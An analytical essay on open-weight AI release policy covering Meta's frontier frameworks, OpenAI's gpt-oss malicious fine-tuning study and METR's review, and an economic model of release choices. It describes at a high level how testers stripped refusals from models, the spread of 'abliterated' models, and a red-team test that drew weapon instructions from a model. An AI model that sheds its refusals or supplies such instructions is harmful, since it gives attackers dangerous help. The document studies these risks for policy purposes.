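In February 2025 Meta made a public commitment about when it would withhold a model. Its Frontier AI Framework followed from voluntary commitments it had signed the previous May. In the framework, Meta (2025) describes catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and "threat scenarios" in which a model might help cause them. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta's evaluators test how much the model would help and place it in one of three risk categories.

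Meta replaced this document in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of human control over AI as a third kind of catastrophe. The new framework keeps the names of the categories but changes their substance.

| Risk category | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk: continue development only if catastrophic risks are at acceptable levels |
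| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help: release | The model could not substantially contribute: deploy |

The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" loosens the policy less than it seems, because the first version also allowed staff to release a high-risk model once they had reduced the risk to moderate, as it instructed them to do. In some respects the new version is stricter. It requires Meta to publish a report on each major release and explain its decision. The 2025 framework covered only catastrophes that nobody could bring about with existing tools. The 2026 framework uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as its baseline, so it no longer excludes a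 catastrophe because a rival's model already makes it possible.

The new framework also demands more of open-weight releases. Meta tests the safeguards on a closed service against people who try to trick the model through its interface. For an open-weight release, it must also consider people who would retrain the model, and must train the model further itself to find out how capable it could become. A model could therefore be acceptable as a closed service but not as an open-weight release.

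Under both versions of the framework, Meta's own staff decide whether to release a model. In the 2025 version, "a leadership team" could approve a release, request more tests or require further safeguards. In 2026 Meta gave this decision to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, with general oversight from the board. Outside experts take part where Meta considers it appropriate. Neither document gives a regulator, an independent auditor or a member of the public the power to stop a release.

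The thresholds also leave much to judgement. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that evaluation methods could not yet definitively measure how much a model helps an attacker, so senior staff would approve the final assessment. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the commitment as very high-level and found the safeguards unpromising. Meta's examples of safeguards included filtering for misuse and blocking users in certain places, neither of which works on a model that someone has downloaded.

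Meta can also change the rules, as it did after fourteen months. The 2025 framework was still valuable, because in it Meta answered the senators' question about when a model should stay private and gave outsiders a standard for criticizing the company, but it left Meta legally free to publish.

### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg signalled a change in July 2025, when he wrote in a Meta memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, that AI far more capable than people would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When investors asked him about it on an earnings call the same day, he said his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything, and that he expected the company to remain a leader in open models.

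On the call he gave two reasons for holding some models back. One was safety as AI approached superintelligence. The other, which Engadget quotes, was that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors".

Muse Spark followed on April 8, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI development from scratch, and that Meta claimed the new model matched its previous one, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing. People could use Muse Spark through Meta's assistant, and systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* describes a private preview in which selected partners could connect their software to it. Meta did not offer the weights for download.

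Meta presented the launch as a step forward in safety. It published the new framework alongside the model and promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that protections would keep pace with the technology. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta's assistant, but that finding did not cover an open-weight release.

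Meta continued to release open models. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer on August 10, and Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States, according to "Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched" (Hindustan Times, August 2026). In September he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (ETV Bharat, September 2026).

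### Was it safety or business?

There is some evidence that safety influenced the change. On a podcast in 2024, well before Muse Spark, Zuckerberg said it might not be safe to publish a model after a significant change in capabilities (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 9, 2026) disclosed that the updated model had reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta released it as a product after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced the risk to moderate. If those protections were mainly refusals and filters, which users can remove from an open-weight model, Meta's framework would have ruled out publishing the weights.

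But that finding is about a later version and came three months after the original Muse Spark launched, so it cannot by itself explain the decision in April.

The commercial explanation fits the April decision at least as well. Zuckerberg had told investors that he was worried about helping competitors. In 2023 Meta was behind and hoped outside developers would help it catch up, but by 2026 it had a costly new way of building models that rivals would have liked to study. Zuckerberg's claim that free weights did not hurt Meta's revenue also depended on Meta not selling access to its models. If the private preview leads to a paid service, Meta will have the same reason as OpenAI to keep its weights secret.

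Muse Glimmer's release does not show whether Meta is worried about danger or about rivals. Meta might have published the model because it had found it to be safe, or because it would lose little by giving it away.

Both concerns probably played a part, since Zuckerberg gave both in the same answer, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much each mattered. The framework requires Meta to explain why it deployed a model, but not why it kept the weights closed. A model that Meta found dangerous but had strong commercial reasons to give away would provide better evidence, but Meta has not disclosed such a case.

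Meta has not attributed the change to any legal duty. In the 2025 memo, Zuckerberg wrote about what Meta would "choose" to publish, and the 2026 framework lists open release among the company's options. The framework also provides for opening a model that starts out closed. If Meta later decided to publish the weights of Muse Spark, the framework would require its staff to reassess the risks and update the public report, but would not require permission from anyone outside the company.

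## What does OpenAI's gpt-oss release show?

OpenAI has more to lose than Meta from publishing model weights because it sells access to its models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two language models under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous, and outside experts commented on their methods. Neither trade-secret law nor copyright required OpenAI to run these tests or seek outside comment.

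### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in the same style. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to generate fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions over the following months and published the weights of the largest in November.

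OpenAI released the model in stages so that it could see how people used a small version before it published a more capable one. It decided for itself when it had seen enough. It could stop at any stage, but it could not withdraw the versions people already had.

For more than five years afterwards, OpenAI kept the weights of its new language models closed, though it published some other kinds of model, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Its release announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), describes the new models as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

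### From announcement to release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan for a new open model in March 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently had great success with its open-weight model, and Altman had conceded OpenAI was on the "wrong side of history" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, Altman said in July that more safety tests were necessary, and OpenAI delayed the release. The delay suggests that safety affected at least the timing. It also gave competitors time to publish their own models, which made gpt-oss look less risky by comparison.

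OpenAI released both models on August 5. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, or weights, and runs on a single data-centre chip. OpenAI claimed that it nearly matched o4-mini, one of its closed models, on reasoning tests. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it.

Both models came with a usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, even commercially. Unlike Meta's licence, Apache 2.0 does not require companies with more than 700 million users to ask permission. Its copyright permission is irrevocable, so OpenAI cannot withdraw it later, although this matters only if copyright covers weights.

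OpenAI did not give away everything. It kept its training data, its training software and the weights of its main commercial models.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

Some customers wanted things that a closed service could not easily provide. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, mentioned fine-tuning for specialized tasks, running a model on the customer's own premises and keeping full control of data. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company could process them with gpt-oss but not with ChatGPT.

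The announcement also presented gpt-oss as an addition to OpenAI's paid models. Those models would still be the best choice for developers who needed to process images, for example, because gpt-oss handles only text. OpenAI could therefore serve customers it would otherwise have lost, without giving away its best products.

OpenAI also gave a geopolitical reason for the release, writing that capable open-weight models made in the United States would help "expand democratic AI rails". The most capable open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss all came from Chinese companies. OpenAI also expected free models to help poorer countries and small organizations that could not afford closed ones.

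These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted to publish a model, but OpenAI relied on an experiment to argue that this model was safe to publish.

### The malicious fine-tuning study

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would retrain the model before using it. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b themselves to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

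OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could gather specialist data but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption makes sense because anyone who could train such a model would have little need for OpenAI's.

The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking AI abilities that could cause severe harm, also covers a third field, AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the framework's threshold and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to close the gap.

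The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It complied with nearly all of them afterward and did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version on biology, with web access, and another on computer-security exercises. They published only an outline of their approach and did not release the altered weights.

They compared the results with those from o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the closed service.

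The table combines their main results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
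| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Hacking puzzles at professional level | None measured | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | None measured | No success without hints, like o3 |

The altered model was therefore weaker than o3 overall, but not on every test. In the study, which used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, it scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 scored higher on that test as well. The altered model and o3 scored about the same on average on four more biology tests, which were run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

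Fine-tuning made the most difference in biology. The original model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to respond, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. The fine-tuned version was still weak at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it further for this. Someone who followed its advice might understand the theory of an experiment but be unable to make it work.

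The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model had not refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it lacked specialist knowledge. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving three quarters of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker on a live network would probably attract attention long before then, but someone privately searching public code for flaws could keep trying.

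The altered gpt-oss generally scored higher than the existing open-weight models on biology tests, but on most of those tests at least one existing model came close to the gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available. The actual addition was probably smaller than the comparison suggested, because the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same web tools, and an attacker could have done both to make those models more capable.

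They also found that an earlier precaution had little effect. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biological material had not been halved. This suggests that a partial reduction is a weak safeguard. It doesn't refute the evidence, reported by Bengio and colleagues, that removing dangerous data can protect a model, because OpenAI kept much of the biology.

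### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the experiment: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR later published its own account of the review.

OpenAI showed METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR and the other reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

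METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth.

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory protocols, where the model was weakest. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had exaggerated the models' performance and specified what kind of attacker it had in mind. These changes made the study a harder test for gpt-oss and made its results easier to interpret.

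The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was METR's call for clear criteria for deciding when a model had "High" capability, the level at which the Preparedness Framework calls for strong safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, explain them or describe how it had recorded them.

METR had reason to ask because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI then used. The exception was ProtocolQA, so a model's result on that test could matter a great deal to its classification. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it was an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. OpenAI refused, saying that no other test gave the same information. Keeping the test was reasonable, but outsiders still could not tell what score would have stopped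 the release.

METR wrote that it had not evaluated "the merits of releasing" the gpt-oss weights. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked for one material change, the removal of a reference to the confidential draft, and METR said its conclusions stayed the same. The review is good evidence that competent outsiders examined and improved the method, but it is not an endorsement of the release.

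### How the results entered the decision

In biology, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, beyond the help already available. A few weeks before gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent as a closed service even though it treated that system as High in biology. OpenAI could not monitor or block people who downloaded gpt-oss, so publishing it would have been much harder to justify if it had been rated High.

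OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the danger the release would add to that already posed by existing models. Wallace and colleagues explained that the company emphasized marginal risk more than in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public.

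The result of that comparison changed while OpenAI was working on it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Because these models were already available, releasing gpt-oss seemed to add less risk than before, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

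Wallace and colleagues recommended looking at absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. OpenAI considered both, and its finding that gpt-oss fell short of High did not depend on what Chinese companies had published.

OpenAI said the findings "informed our decision", which is weaker than saying they determined it. The framework describes a judgement based on all the available evidence, and the study was only part of that evidence. The abstract of the 2026 ICLR conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision and concludes instead that the net new harm is limited.

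### What the study can establish

The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate. Its results suggest that a skilled team using the methods of mid-2025 probably could not have quickly turned gpt-oss into something far more dangerous than o3. OpenAI used its own training software, which was probably better than what most attackers would have had, and the reviewers had a chance to identify obvious ways to draw more capability from the model.

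It is harder to conclude that gpt-oss was safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the altered model had helped a tester through every step of a laboratory procedure, OpenAI would have known that it had that ability. Its failure might have meant that it lacked the ability, or that the researchers had not found how to elicit it.

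Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons they might have underestimated the model. Their specialist training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, which serious attackers look for. They used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by having several AI agents divide the work. They also did not try to restore the filtered-out biology through large-scale training. The model card warns that the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds.

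Most of the tests also scored the model's answers to harmless questions about related skills, while OpenAI's biology threshold concerns what a novice could do with a model's help. The scores could therefore understate or overstate how much the model would help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Experiments that compare novices with and without the model would come closer to the threshold, but they are slow, and researchers cannot ethically have participants make a real weapon.

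Zhang criticizes developers for leaving their assumptions about attackers vague. OpenAI did comparatively well, partly because METR had pressed it to be specific, but its assumptions still left out some plausible cases. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the improved weights, which someone with far less skill could then misuse. METR was not asked to assess that possibility.

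An even greater difficulty is that the methods for fine-tuning gpt-oss and the software around it will improve, even though its published weights will not change. Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity involved mishandling tools and stopping too early, and better software might correct some of these without retraining. OpenAI could repeat its test every year, but if the model eventually proved too dangerous, the company could not recall the copies.

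Newer models make this problem matter less in practice for gpt-oss. Zhang notes that by December 2025, one of DeepSeek's open-weight models outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. An attacker would now have little reason to improve a weaker model from the previous summer. But this is because more capable models have spread, so it isn't evidence that the overall danger has fallen.

People have removed the safeguards from gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, reports hundreds of versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. This confirms that OpenAI was right to test the model without its refusals, but it is not evidence that anyone has used those versions to cause serious harm.

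### Who chose the test and the threshold?

Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss under its own framework and without external oversight. OpenAI did consult outsiders, and their advice changed the experiment, but it was not binding. OpenAI chose the fields to test, the kind of attacker to assume and the models to compare. It also set the threshold, kept the details private and judged whether gpt-oss had reached the threshold.

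OpenAI had the training software, the data and the staff who knew the model best, which is a good argument for letting it run the experiment. An outside laboratory without them would probably have produced a weaker attack and a more reassuring result. The argument is much less persuasive for letting OpenAI set the risk threshold. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify a company to decide how much biological risk other people should accept, especially when it expects to benefit from the release.

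Trade-secret law and copyright did not affect the quality of the review. They would have left OpenAI just as free to publish the weights if it had skipped the study, rejected all of METR's recommendations or rated the model High, although any promises it had made to partners such as Microsoft could have limited that freedom.

OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss that would answer dangerous questions, in order to imitate an attacker's work, and kept their weights secret. Trade secret law would have let OpenAI sue for misappropriation if an employee had leaked the weights, but it would not have stopped the company from publishing them itself.

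### Later open-weight releases

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. A website could use one to find posts that break its rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the models as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, released under the same Apache licence.

OpenAI did not report a new malicious fine-tuning test for the gpt-oss-safeguard models. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company had added no biological or cybersecurity data and therefore "determined" that the earlier study also applied to these models. OpenAI did run ordinary safety tests, such as checking how the models responded to harmful requests in a chat.

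The reasoning seems sound in this case, because an attacker could already download the original gpt-oss, and training a model to classify content was unlikely to teach it much about making a virus. But OpenAI alone decided that the old result was close enough, and it could make the same judgement about a model that differed more.

OpenAI has also released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data* gives its licence as Apache 2.0. Such a narrow model gives an attacker much less to build on than gpt-oss does, so testing its biological abilities would matter less.

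OpenAI's approach would be harder to sustain with a more capable general model. OpenAI does not describe any model on its main list of releases since July 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, as open-weight. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought developers would then need new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and society would need better defences against biological threats and cyberattacks.

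## Do a developer's reasons for publishing match the public interest?

Meta and OpenAI each had commercial reasons for choosing which weights to publish. A developer acting on such reasons sometimes makes the decision that is also best for everyone else. At other times it publishes a model that does outsiders more harm than good, or withholds one that would have helped them.

### When the interests align

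Keeping a dangerous model's weights secret protects both the company that sells access to it and the public. If the weights got out, the company would lose revenue and the public would lose the protection of the company's filters and monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that some people had used Anthropic's Claude models in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts that misused its models, and had used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could see this activity partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees.

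Publishing can also serve both the developer and the public. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, may win the company customers while being of little use to an attacker. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Published weights fit the economic definition of that term well, since one person can use them without leaving less for others, and the developer cannot easily keep anyone out. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei was conceding a point to his competitors.

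In both examples the developer reaches a good result without having to consider anyone else. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that subscription income, usage data and customers' dependence on a service are worth just as much to a developer when keeping the weights secret does nothing for security.

### What other people gain from open weights

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort the benefits of open weights into four groups. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

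The first benefit is oversight. Outside researchers can look for flaws and biases in a published model and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Testers can also attack it with the tools a criminal would use, which is a more realistic test than sending questions to a hosted service.

Publishing weights also helps researchers study how a model produces its answers, because they can examine the values inside it, whereas a hosted service returns only the answers. Other researchers can repeat the developer's safety tests, but they cannot repeat the training unless the developer releases its data and code as well.

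Open weights also let people use AI where a hosted service would not suit them. An organization that must keep its data in-house can run the model itself, and an office with a poor internet connection can run it offline. A university can train the model further in a language with too few speakers to interest a large company.

The last benefit is a wider spread of power. If many organizations can run and adapt an advanced model, a few companies have less control over its price and its rules. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia published on July 24, 2026, stresses this benefit, arguing that open weights create competition among chip suppliers, cloud companies and application makers as well as among model developers. Amodei disagreed with other parts of the letter but accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers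 more control.

Many of the people who describe these benefits also profit from them. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Z.ai publishes models of its own. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the letter's other signatories. The benefits are real, but no signatory had much reason to discuss the drawbacks. The article calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denied.

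The size of the benefit also depends on who can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips to run it. A cloud company can supply that many, but a small hospital would have to rent the model from one. The hospital might still pay less than before, because several cloud companies could offer the same model.

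### Publishing too much

A company can gain a great deal from giving a model away. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes openness as a competitive choice that can cut a developer's costs or attract customers who care about price. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for releases that serve a company's own goals, including winning users early. Once programmers build products around one company's model, they are more likely to use that company's later models and other services.

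A free model can also hurt a rival that sells access to something similar, since the rival must lower its price or lose customers.

The developer receives these gains, while much of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written fraud is unlikely to know which model the fraudster used, let alone recover the money from its developer. Commey concludes that open release can be "privately excessive" when the developer gains adoption and others bear the harm from misuse.

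Even a conscientious developer could underestimate the harm, because it cannot see what people do with a published model. Mindgard, which sells AI security, told CBS News that it had got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin. Moonshot knew of the test only because Mindgard reported it, and had not replied. The test does not show that anyone used the model to hurt people, but Moonshot would not be able to see it if someone had.

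### Withholding too much

A developer may also make the opposite mistake and keep a fairly safe model closed to avoid losing sales to competitors, even though other people would gain far more from its release than the company would lose. This mistake is harder to notice because nobody can point to a cure or a product that did not appear.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between immediate revenue from selling access and the improvements outside programmers would contribute to an open model. Small companies with few products that could use the model prefer the revenue. Companies that dominate the market for such products have enough resources of their own that outside help adds little. The paper also finds that for-profit organizations are on average 14–18% less likely to open-source a model. This could mean that they withhold too much, that other organizations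 publish too much, or that the two groups train different kinds of model.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show how large the gap between private and public gain could be. They add the gain to consumers to the profits of two developers and a company that builds on their models. In one calculation this total is 60.5 when the first developer chooses how open to be, and 193.5 when a rule makes it fully open. The developer's preferred strategy earns it less than 3% more than its next best one, so a small private advantage can come with a large public loss. But the total leaves out harm from misuse, and the figures come from a single set of assumed inputs.

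### Commey's model of the decision

Commey's preprint covers both mistakes in one economic model. It starts with a company that has already trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and compares the company's choice with the best choice for society.

The company's objective is U = π − χJ, where π is the profit from a particular way of releasing the model and J is the total harm to society, with future harm counting for less than present harm. The share of that harm the company bears is χ. A company with χ = 0 ignores the harm, and one with χ = 1 treats all of it as its own loss.

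In shortened form, society's objective is W = B − J − I. B is the total benefit over time, including privacy, competition and local control. J is the same total harm as before. I is a one-time loss for irreversible damage, such as the loss from being unable to recall published weights.

The company's objective therefore differs from society's. It includes only part of the harm and leaves out benefits to other people unless the company can charge for them.

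One public benefit does enter the company's objective indirectly. If defenders use a published model to prevent attacks, J falls, and a company that bore a large share of all harm would have a reason to help them. But it is hard to imagine a court making a company pay for an attack that its unpublished model might have prevented. A court is much more likely to make it pay for harm caused by a model it released.

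Commey quantifies only society's side and gives no values for π or χ. The results below therefore rank ways of releasing a model by their effect on society and do not predict what companies will do.

### Whom withholding delays

People often defend secrecy as a way to gain time, and Commey asks who has to wait. Secrecy could delay a volunteer who maintains widely used software longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service. An intelligence service that cannot download a model may steal it, distill it, reach it through an intermediary or use a comparable model from another country, while the volunteer may have none of these options.

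Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries have the means to look for a substitute. Defenders are the many organizations and individuals who could use the model for protection. Opportunistic adversaries would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble for it.

In the model, each of the first two groups finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with the same chance of success at every moment. This chance is the group's substitution rate, λ (lambda), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

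The main result on delay is that, while the developer withholds the model, adversaries can expect more time with the capability than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. This follows almost directly from Commey's formula for that time, λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes and ρ is the rate at which future time is discounted, set at 0.35 a year. At the starting values, the formula gives 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so secrecy gives adversaries a modest advantage.

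After one year of secrecy, about 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have found a substitute. Publishing at the start would have given the capability to everyone in both groups, a gain of about 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. Almost no opportunistic adversaries would have found a substitute, so their gain from publication would be nearly 100 points.

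Different assumptions reverse the result. With a substitution rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, they can gain more from publication when the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Amodei thinks biology may be such a case. The companies argued in their letter that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and that open models broaden defence. Amodei answered that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Attackers could therefore have the advantage even if both sides received the same model on the same day. The companies' argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where a defender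 can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it.

### Comparing four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies. The table gives society's welfare under each policy at the starting values, and the share of 2,048 other input combinations in which each is best.

| Policy | What the developer does | Welfare at the starting values | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
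| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and offers a hosted or restricted service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with refusals built in | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

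The welfare units have no meaning outside the model, so only the comparison matters. A negative value means the harms and losses exceed the benefits.

The ranking shows how both mistakes could arise. Controlled access ranks third, but a company that made its money from subscriptions might choose it. Minimally restricted release ranks last, but it might attract the most users to a company that wanted its model to become a standard.

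At the starting values, the defender-first window does best, but it beats immediate release with safeguards by only 0.045. Its best length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum allowed, and Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation. The window helps only if the chosen defenders put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is about 72% at the starting values. If defenders were slow and adversaries quick, the chance could be as low as 11% with a one-year window, and a longer window would barely help.

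Commey chose the starting values to illustrate how the different forces interact, then varied thirteen inputs together across chosen ranges to get the 2,048 combinations. None of the inputs is an estimate of a real quantity, so the 43.6% for safeguarded open weights is only the share of combinations, 893 in all, in which this policy won. It is not the probability that publishing is right.

The results depend heavily on the choice of input ranges. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges. When Commey widened them, it was best in 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. An advocate of either policy could find inputs to support it.

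Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grow. The ranking depends at least as much on those benefits as on how fast adversaries find substitutes, so arguing only about delay leaves out much of the problem.

Commey's assumption that built-in safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them, seems especially doubtful. Opportunists don't have to remove the safeguards themselves because, as Tse and colleagues note, one person can strip them from a model and pass the altered version to many others. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse.

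With Commey's formulas and other starting values unchanged, controlled access ranks above immediate safeguarded release if the safeguards deter less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse. If they deter none, controlled access ranks first among the four policies. Nobody has measured how much misuse they actually deter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the benefits of open weights as clear, but says it is unclear how effective safeguards will be or how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

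### Two cases with invented numbers

Making a developer pay for more of the harm affects the two mistakes differently. The original example below shows why, with Commey's formula for the company and invented numbers. Society's total includes the developer's profit, and χ runs from 0 to 1.

In Case A, a company would publish a powerful general model to take customers from a rival. It would profit by 50. Other people would receive benefits worth 100 and suffer harm worth 200.

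In Case B, a company sells access to a model that is useful in medical research. The company would lose 30 by publishing the weights, because some customers would stop paying. Other people would receive benefits worth 150 and suffer harm worth 50.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit from publishing | 50 | −30 |
| Benefit to others | 100 | 150 |
| Harm to others | 200 | 50 |
| **Result for society** | **−50** | **70** |
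| Result for the developer if χ = 0 | 50 | −30 |
| Result for the developer if χ = 0.1 | 30 | −35 |
| Result for the developer if χ = 0.25 | 0 | −42.5 |
| Result for the developer if χ = 1 | −150 | −80 |

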